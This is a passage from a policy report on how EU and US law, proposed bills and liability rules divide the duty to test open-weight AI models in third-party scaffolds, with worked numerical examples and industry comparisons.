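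The last condition is demanding for open weights because the releaser can rule out almost no set-up. If people run comparable models in Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw, the releaser should test its model in equivalent set-ups. A plain ReAct loop would often be inadequate, since Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with a planner, actor and rater in Starace's experiment. A releaser that knew about such a design and reported only the lower score would struggle to show that it had met Appendix 3.2.

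It is harder to check whether a releaser's tests match the abilities of misusers. The code doesn't specify how skilled misusers are at elicitation, but its rules on weight theft describe an outside group of about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A releaser could reasonably assume the same group when it tests for misuse, since people who can download the weights could spend the whole budget on fine-tuning and scaffolds. OpenAI assumed a similar budget when it tested gpt-oss. Its fine-tuning would probably meet this standard, but its basic scaffolds might not.

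The code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and says evaluators need enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the releaser searches early and can't find qualified evaluators.

The releaser must send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These samples could show that an agent gave up early or mishandled its tools, even if the overall score looks convincing.

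### Scaffolds nobody has written yet

The code deals with later scaffolds through a safety margin and continued monitoring.

| Scaffold | What the code requires of the releaser |
|---|---|
| In known use with similar models | Test in an equivalent scaffold (Appendix 3.2) |
| Within the abilities of likely misusers | Match their elicitation (Appendix 3.2) |
| Not yet written | Leave a margin, and state what would undermine the decision to release (Measures 4.1 and 7.2) |
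| Appears after release | Monitor use, and reassess if the decision no longer holds (Measures 3.5 and 7.6) |

Measure 4.1 sets no figure for the margin, and the developers' own rules also leave it mostly to judgement. But under the measure, the margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A releaser should therefore keep a record of how far outsiders have exceeded its earlier scores. If its last three models eventually gained 8, 12 and 17 points on a hacking test in other people's scaffolds, it would need a good reason to allow only 10 points for the next one.

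Under Measure 7.2, the releaser's report must give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For a model that scored 40 with a margin of 15, the report might name any scaffold that raises its score above 55. The AI Office and outside evaluators could then check whether any scaffold had passed that bound. But the public may never see this condition, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

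After release, the company must keep collecting information about what the model can do. Measure 3.5 suggests watching software repositories and public forums, supporting outside research and running public leaderboards, all of which can work for open weights. But the company will usually learn about a private scaffold only if someone reports it or investigators recover it after an attack.

Measure 3.5 also requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can provide much of this access. But if a company has made a version without refusals for its own tests, evaluators should be able to use that too, so they don't have to build one. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

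Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the releaser must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The examples include access to additional tools, more computation at the time of use, and changes in how people integrate the model into systems. The update requires a full new risk assessment. The releaser therefore has the duty to retest even when someone else caused the change, for example by building a new scaffold.

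This duty applies only once the releaser finds out, and the code then allows a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the releaser must also update its report at least every six months, unless their capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. Unchanged weights alone are a poor basis for claiming this exception, because the code lists access to tools and computing power among a model's affordances, and these can change without new training.

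The code is less clear about when monitoring ends. The monitoring period lasts until the model's "retirement" from being available on the market. A releaser that deletes its own download page could argue that it has retired the model, even though other repositories still offer copies.

### Relief for similar models

The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The releaser can skip outside evaluators and routine six-monthly updates, provided the comparison holds for the relevant risks. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially add to the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

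This relief saves work when a company publishes a smaller version of a model it has already tested thoroughly. It is riskier when the two models respond differently to scaffolds. A company that knew of such a difference could not claim the relief, but a lightweight test might not reveal the difference.

The rules offer some protection against the small increases described earlier, in which each release becomes the baseline for the next. A reference model must either have come onto the market before the code's safety chapter appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model in detail, which the code presumes for the company's own models. For a competitor's model, the company needs enough information to carry out a full assessment, and published weights alone wouldn't provide that. A model that was excused from parts of the assessment apparently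 couldn't become the next reference unless the company completed those parts.

If a reference model proves dangerous in a new scaffold, it loses its status as a reference. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. One scaffold could therefore require new tests of several models. Six months is a long time for open-weight models, because people can try the scaffold on all of them immediately.

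### Why recall comes too late

Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they become unacceptable later, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps can work for a closed model, but not for copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. A Commission order to recall the model has the same limitation, and a fine would punish the releaser without making the weights less dangerous.

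The part of Measure 4.2 that applies before release is more useful. If a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must make sure they "are and will remain acceptable" before proceeding. Suppose a model scores 55, the danger threshold is 60, and outside scaffolds usually add ten points within a year. A strict reading would prevent the company from publishing the weights without some protection that still works after release. The code doesn't define "soon", but it requires companies to look 12 months ahead when they review their safety frameworks.

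Measure 5.1 supports this strict reading because it requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. Filters on a hosted service would therefore do little to justify an open release. The measure also suggests offering a model to selected users before publishing its weights.

The code's duty to protect model weights from theft ends once the weights are public. A company also need not protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it means one developer's open release can reduce the security duties of others, but it does not excuse them from evaluating their own models.

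### Article 25 and agentic features

Article 25 contains most of the Act's rules on passing responsibility from one system supplier to another. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Its duties then include a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

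If the letting agency gave its agent a payment tool, Article 25 would probably not apply, because booking and paying plumbers is not a listed high-risk purpose. If the agency later used the same agent to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without changing any code. The new use would trigger this change, regardless of the agent's hacking ability or knowledge of biological weapons.

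*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to several examples. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In one example, a company builds a tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist. Because the company has changed that system's purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs.

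Schnurr then considers a provider that adds planning, reasoning and outside tools to a general-purpose system. The resulting agent might perform high-risk tasks on its own during a broader job, although nobody deployed it for them. For example, the letting agency might ask its agent to handle the office's email backlog, and the agent might sort the job applications it finds there. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

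The Commission's May 2026 draft guidance on high-risk systems would address some of these cases. Mayer Brown explains that a provider would have to treat a system as high-risk if it presented the system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. Sellers of general-purpose agents would then have to assess their products for these uses or exclude the uses in the documentation. Many will probably exclude them because that costs much less, and a customer that used the agent for recruitment anyway would then be responsible.

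Article 25 deals better with scaffolds when the system is already high-risk, because a company that substantially modifies such a system can become its provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr's list of changes that might qualify includes new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. An outside company that added a planner and web access to an existing recruitment system could therefore become its provider and have to assess it again.

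The initial assessment largely determines what counts as a modification. A provider that planned for several scaffolds and model upgrades in that assessment can make those changes later without a new one. This could encourage providers to test more combinations in advance, as long as regulators don't let them describe planned changes so broadly that almost anything fits. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is no baseline for judging how much a new scaffold has changed them.

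Connected systems cause another difficulty, because updating one can affect the others. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system calculates the risk of surgery and another uses that score to decide when to alert ward staff. An update that improves the first system but changes the pattern of its scores may make the ward system perform worse, although nobody has altered it. A scaffold that passes work between several models could fail in the same way, with no single change large enough to require a new assessment. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though this would raise compliance costs.

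Even a thorough assessment under Article 25 would miss much of the danger from open weights. An assessment of a recruitment agent covers accuracy, bias, human oversight and similar matters, but would not normally test whether the same model and tools could break into a company network. XBOW's product would be a more obvious candidate for such a test, but the Act does not list security testing in itself as a high-risk purpose.

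### What the companies have to tell each other

The Digital Omnibus made the duty to share information under Article 25 more specific. When another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original system's provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. A scaffold builder would want much the same from the developer that released the weights. But the duty falls on the original system's provider, so it may not apply to a developer that published only a model. It also doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

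A separate rule requires suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, which would include many free scaffolds, but it does not exempt releasers of general-purpose models. A releaser would probably struggle to make individual agreements with thousands of companies that download its weights anonymously. Standard terms published with the model might help, and the AI Office may draft voluntary terms for such contracts.

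Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to notify the system's original provider. A scaffold builder whose product raises a model's hacking score by 17 points may therefore have no duty under the Act to tell the releaser, even though the releaser can't reassess the model until it hears about the change. The code encourages cooperation with downstream companies but can't require it from those that haven't signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns how a single model provider divides responsibility internally.

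The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, which could clarify when a builder must test a new scaffold and whom it should tell. They were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. They had probably not appeared by 24 November, since neither Mayer Brown's July review of new guidance nor Uuk's newsletter of that date includes them. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether its future work should cover AI agents.

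## How United States law divides the duty to test

American law has no rules like the EU code's on which scaffolds a releaser must test. California requires developers of the largest models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The federal government tests some models before release, but only by agreement. In August 2026, the White House left open-weight models out of its new testing arrangement.

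### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its duties on whoever trained the model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a "frontier developer" is an organisation that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

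California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take slightly less computing than the EU's threshold and about one-fourteenth of California's. California's officials also have less power than the European Commission to extend the rules to a smaller model that proves highly capable. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a developer and instead told a state department to recommend changes each year.

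A developer's later training counts towards the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications alongside the original training run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Writing a scaffold adds nothing to the total. It is less clear whether the law applies to someone else who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold, though a person who briefly fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals has hardly "trained" it in the ordinary sense.

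Publishing weights almost certainly counts as deploying the model, since others can then use, copy and modify it. DLA Piper (2025) notes that a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

Most of these duties concern disclosure. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, a large developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses for catastrophic risk, how it assesses its protections before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for how hard the developer must try to draw out a model's capabilities. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, an earlier version only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and lawmakers later dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A developer could apparently comply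 by disclosing that it tests for hacking in a single ReAct loop, though such a test would often fall short of the EU code.

SB 53 gives a careful developer a reason to think about other people's scaffolds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If an agent shut down a power grid, the model would usually have contributed materially even if someone else wrote the scaffold. The developer might still argue that it could not have foreseen the scaffold, but that would be a poor argument if the scaffold was a common tool loop rather than a new design.

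Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that the law covers models that people develop, deploy or operate in New York, and that the "frontier developer" is again whoever trained the model.

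Hochul's approval memo lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party modified, according to a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This concession is fair because the developer has no logs from the third party's machines. It also suggests that Hochul expected some reports about copies the developer no longer controlled. The passage refers to a "modified" model, so it may not cover an incident involving unchanged weights in a new scaffold.

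Someone who only builds a scaffold has no duties under either law, because neither treats building a scaffold as training a model. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the unamended RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The amended definition of a developer does not include them either. XBOW, whose whole product is a scaffold for hacking, would therefore have no duty to test the models it uses, as long as it trained no frontier model. A company that both trains models and sells agents has duties only for the models it trained.

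### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI, the federal centre that tested GLM-5.2, already had voluntary collaborations with developers, which it expanded in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies a much larger role.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Under the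 order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

That distinction appeared in the detailed framework, which officials previewed to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that the framework exempted American companies' open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Axios also reported a provision that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

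Although the review is voluntary, the exemption still spares companies that publish weights from pressure to take part and from a possible delay. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later, and OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework.

Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives a fuller defence. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would add paperwork without providing equal protection. The difference is real, but it is a better argument for testing open models first, because a bad result can keep their weights out of attackers' hands only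 during the 30 days before release.

Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and defenders of that decision cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

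Chilson's distinction is useful for scaffolds because the NSA could keep its hacking tasks secret and still publish how many scaffolds it uses, the token budget and the margin it leaves for better elicitation. Without those details, a developer whose model falls below the threshold cannot tell whether the model is safely below it or the NSA used a weak scaffold.

Officials were already reconsidering the exemption when they announced it. According to Mitchell's sources, the administration told companies at the August meeting that it might include open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models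 remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether officials had added open models.

The administration has since gone further with developers in general. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the deadline applies to companies that publish weights, it could do more for open models than the August framework did, provided the auditors finish before the weights are published.

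### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues say that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test | What the government could block |
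|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | In the July text, developers, with licensed outside organisations reviewing the largest | In the July text, a model's release or internal use, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | A federal evaluation system | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Dangerous models; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

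The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The original version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The revised version does not override stronger state laws.

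The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers open weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing weights for other people to put in scaffolds. Most duties fall on the developer that trained the model, so a scaffold builder that passed the same weights on to its customers would not take on those duties.

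The bill also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had offered a model through its own servers for three months would need a new assessment before publishing the weights, if publication changed the risk enough. This suits staged release, because the developer would have to reconsider the danger just before giving up control.

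Adding a feature can also be a substantial modification, so a developer's own new scaffold could count. The definition leaves open whether a change made by an outsider counts. However, the developer decides whether a modification has occurred, and it may never hear of a private scaffold. The new regulator would have 180 days to write detailed criteria and could settle the question, for example by requiring a new assessment when a releaser learns that an outside scaffold has exceeded its margin.

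An outsider who fine-tunes a model probably would not become a frontier developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the threshold of 10^26 operations includes later substantial modifications, but the bill itself counts modifications "the developer applies". The bill has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for passing the original developer's duties to a modifier.

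The bill's definition of catastrophic risk affects the marginal-risk argument. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse its model's answers about weapons by pointing to a rival model that gives the same ones. This would help prevent each release from raising the baseline for the next. Another clause weakens this protection by counting help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that anything a downloadable rival provides is public, and the regulator would need to close that gap.

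The strongest checks apply to the largest companies. A developer must publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verification organisation also reviews whether its risk controls are adequate. Because both the revenue and spending thresholds must be met, a company that spent $3 billion on training and earned $40 million would avoid both levels of checks, even if its model were the most dangerous one available for download. Companies that give their weights away leave much of the hosting revenue to others, so they are more likely to miss the revenue threshold than companies that sell access.

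For the models it covers, the licensing system gives verifiers reason to keep up with new scaffolds. An applicant must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in technology, and the regulator must revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete. A verifier can also lose its licence if models it verified lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier that kept testing in a plain loop after attackers had moved to better scaffolds would therefore risk losing its licence.

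Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Of the powers in the three bills, pre-release approval suits open weights best, because an emergency order can't recall downloaded copies. This assumes that publishing weights counts as a release. Because copies can't be recalled, the regulator would also need a higher standard for open models than for closed ones.

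The regulator could allow for later scaffolds by requiring an elicitation margin, or by approving hosted access first and the weights later. If it approved a model based on one good score in one scaffold, the releaser would have government backing for a result that might soon no longer hold when the model is used with someone else's software.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could test versions of models that don't refuse requests and read transcripts before release, which would make it much easier to notice when a model fails for reasons a better scaffold could fix. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, by then they will match closed models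 that won't be released for another 11 to 14 months.

### Developers outside American jurisdiction

Moonshot and Z.ai publish two of the strongest families of open-weight models from China. A company with no staff or property in the United States can ignore an American duty to test, even if the wording of the law covers it. RAISE, for example, covers large enough models that operate in New York, and the FRONTIER Act applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A regulator could threaten a Chinese company's sales of hosted access to American customers, but that would have little effect on a company that only uploads model files.

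The federal framework is no better able to make Chinese developers test their models, because it relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the U.S. government. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Only the Chinese government could readily compel these developers to test before publishing, and American officials would then depend on its standards and its willingness to share the results.

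This weakens the case for testing American open models, but does not defeat it. In early December, the leading American open model was well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. As long as that remains true, the first dangerous open model is more likely to come from China, and delaying every American release would burden Moonshot's competitors while doing little for safety. A rule that applied only to models more capable than any already available for download would avoid most of that burden, and would already be in place if an American company took the lead.

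American law can reach distributors of Chinese models more easily than it can reach the developers. It could require repositories and hosting companies with American operations to check that a qualified evaluator has tested a large model in several current scaffolds before they offer it. Distributors could share one set of results, though most would need a public evaluator to build the tests and judge the transcripts.

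A rule like this would mainly protect honest customers, because an attacker could download the same weights from a foreign site and run them privately. The rule would also need to cover converted and fine-tuned copies, or a host could remove the tested original and keep serving a more popular untested version.

Duties on deployers would reach fewer people but could be more specific. A federal agency could refuse to buy any agent whose supplier had not tested the exact combination of model and scaffold, regardless of where the weights came from. In August, officials were negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models separately from the testing framework, and one of Axios's interviewees called the restrictions "an access and procurement fight." A ban based on a model's country of origin would be simpler to enforce than a testing requirement, but it would not address American models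 in dangerous scaffolds. It would also deprive defenders of tools like the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in at the company.

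## Liability law and proposals for dividing the duty

European and American statutes put most testing duties on whoever trained the model and few on scaffold builders. Lawmakers who wanted to divide these duties differently could ask who knows about a danger, who can reduce it, who can do so at the lowest cost, who profits, and whom a court or regulator can reach.

| | Weight releaser | Scaffold builder | Deployer | Public evaluator |
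|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the danger | Training data and early results, but not later scaffolds | Its own tools and prompts | Its users, records and permissions | Dangerous subjects and public scaffolds |
| Can reduce it | Greatly before release, barely afterwards | Through default settings and updates | By limiting what the agent may do | By warning others, unless a law gives it more power |
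| Tests most cheaply | Weapons and hacking, in existing scaffolds | Its own new tools | Mistakes in its own work | Old weights in new scaffolds |
| Profits | Sometimes, through hosting or reputation | Usually, if it sells the product | Yes, through saved labour | No |
| Within reach of the law | If it does business in the country | If it sells there | Yes, unless it is hiding | Yes |

Who can test most cheaply depends on the danger. Suppose a thorough test for help with weapons costs $2 million. A releaser would pay that once, while 10,000 businesses that each spent $5,000 on a worse test would pay $50 million in total. But a letting agency can test its AI agent for mistakes with tenants' emails very cheaply by using its own records, whereas a releaser would have to recreate 10,000 different offices.

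Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay for safety evaluations than for deciding who should run them. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, published by a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that companies which create AI models should bear the cost of the risk, most of which now falls on the small businesses and citizens who adopt AI. This is persuasive for a company that earns billions from its models, but less so for a university that gives its weights away while another firm makes money selling an agent built on them. That firm may lack the expertise to test for risks in a field such as virology, but it could help pay for experts to do so.

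### Regulating upstream or downstream

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers this choice in detail for the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. This covers changes to the weights or to the system around them, so it includes scaffold builders, whom the EU's one-third rule leaves out. The definition excludes businesses that use a model without modifying it.

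One option is to regulate the developers who build on existing models. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous product, and honest developers would know what to do. But there are many such developers to regulate. During 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000. Rules would also burden small companies most, and a developer may know too little about the underlying model to find the danger.

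Governments could instead make the original developer manage the risk from modifications. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty: testing likely modifications, monitoring customers, restricting what they can change, vetting them, leaving larger safety buffers, setting licence terms and sharing information. This approach would keep the number of regulated companies small and build on what some developers already do. But the regulator could not act against a reckless modifier, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was forbidden to do itself. Developers might also ban useful modifications to be safe.

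Williams and colleagues accept that many of these duties are impractical for open models. Upstream regulation of open weights therefore mostly means requiring the releaser to test likely scaffolds, leave a safety margin and publish its findings.

The third option is to clarify how liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new rules. This is cheap and quick to revise, but many builders would ignore the guidance, and courts develop the law slowly.

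Williams and colleagues recommend guidance whether or not a government regulates models, and duties for upstream developers where it does. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers later if modified models still caused enough harm. They have found few verified cases of such harm so far, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Waiting for such proof is reasonable for bad advice or petty fraud, but unwise for biological weapons, because the first proven case could be a disaster.

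Under their sketch of a downstream rule, a developer who modifies an already regulated model would, in certain cases, have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that new protections deal with it. This would apply if the developer knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think the modification could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the releaser or a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields.

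Under this filter, the letting agency would have no duties for its plumber-booking product. A company that connected a regulated open-weight model to hacking tools probably would have duties, even if it left the model's refusals alone. This result is sensible, and no threshold based on training compute would produce it.

The third question is the weak point, because a builder that never tests for hacking may have no reason to believe its product is good at it. A legislature could fix this by requiring anyone who sells a scaffold with security or laboratory tools to run a short standard test. The first question also leaves a gap. Davidson and colleagues described a scaffold in which GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4, so a builder might raise an unregulated model to the level of a regulated one and still have no duties.

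Williams and colleagues also list narrower criteria that a regulator could use, including how much a modification raises the cost of running the model. The cost criterion would cover some scaffolds, such as Poetiq's, which made Gemini 3 Pro about 38 times as expensive to run on the ARC puzzles. It would miss changes that add little cost, such as the short added instructions in *Self-Harness*. The gain in capability is a better measure of danger, but someone has to run a test to measure it.

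### Aircraft, medicines and explosives

Williams and colleagues look for precedents in other industries. In the US and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which covers both the wingtips and their effect on the whole aircraft.

A company that makes a generic medicine must show that the medicine is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, the maker of an approved medicine can make a minor change by notifying the regulator but needs approval for a major one.

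Controls on chemicals and food start with the supplier. Sellers of certain ingredients for explosives in the EU must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives must give directions for safe use, and European food businesses must be able to identify their suppliers and buyers.

| Product | Is the modifier known? | Is the component fixed? | Can anyone recall it? |
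|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes, it applies for a certificate | Yes, the certified design | Yes, regulators can ground the aircraft |
| Medicines | Yes, it applies for approval | Yes, a defined ingredient and dose | Yes, until patients take it |
| Explosive ingredients | The seller knows the first buyer | Yes | Rarely, but each batch is finite |
| Food additives | Yes, through sales records | Yes | Yes, until people eat it |
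| Open weights | Often not | The file is, but its abilities depend on the scaffold | No |

Aviation offers the best example of how to test, because whoever modifies an aircraft has to assess the whole aircraft after the change. A company that sells a scaffold could likewise assess the model and scaffold together. The comparison fails for attackers, who can easily run a model in secret, whereas an uncertified airliner is hard to fly unnoticed.

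Equivalence, the standard for generic medicines, suits a compressed copy of a model better than a scaffold, which is usually built to make the model do more. Dividing changes into minor and major is more useful for scaffolds. Giving the model a command line is clearly a major change. Rewriting a prompt seems minor, but the builder would have to test it to be sure.

Ingredients for explosives are the closest match to open weights. The seller loses control of them at the sale, so the law requires a check on the buyer beforehand. But unlike a bag of fertiliser, which runs out, a single download can be copied a million times, and whoever publishes weights to everyone has no buyer to check. The comparison therefore supports withholding the most dangerous weights rather than improving the download page.

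### Liability in place of assigned tests

A legislature can make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much testing is worthwhile, instead of specifying the tests itself. A company that cares only about money will run a test if the test costs less than q × Δp × L, where q is the chance that a victim wins a claim, Δp is how much the test lowers the chance of an accident, and L is the loss from an accident.

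Suppose a safety test costs a scaffold's builder $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. If victims always win their lawsuits, the test saves the builder an average of $500,000 in damages (0.005 × $100 million), so the builder will run it. A regulator doesn't have to know which scaffold is dangerous, because the builder has that information and a reason to use it.

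This works only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to a design choice and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. In most negligence cases, the victim must also prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Government testing guidance could help, since a court might use it to judge what reasonable care involves. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents but creates no new liability for harm, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes.

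### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to apply strict liability to software, so a company will have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that first reach the market after 9 December 2026, when national laws are due (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Some countries will be late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Weights published before the deadline stay under the old rules, but a new agent product built on them would come under the new ones.

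A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products expected to be used with it. For a model, those would include common scaffolds. An injured claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

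The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects compliance with the AI Act and similar laws to become the working benchmark for whether a product is defective. A company that skipped a test the AI Act required could then have a much harder time defending a claim, and such claims would become a second way to enforce the Act's testing duties.

If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from the maker of either. The component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in the instructions that product's maker gave. A licence cannot limit what a company owes an injured person, so the disclaimers in open-weight licences would not be a defence.

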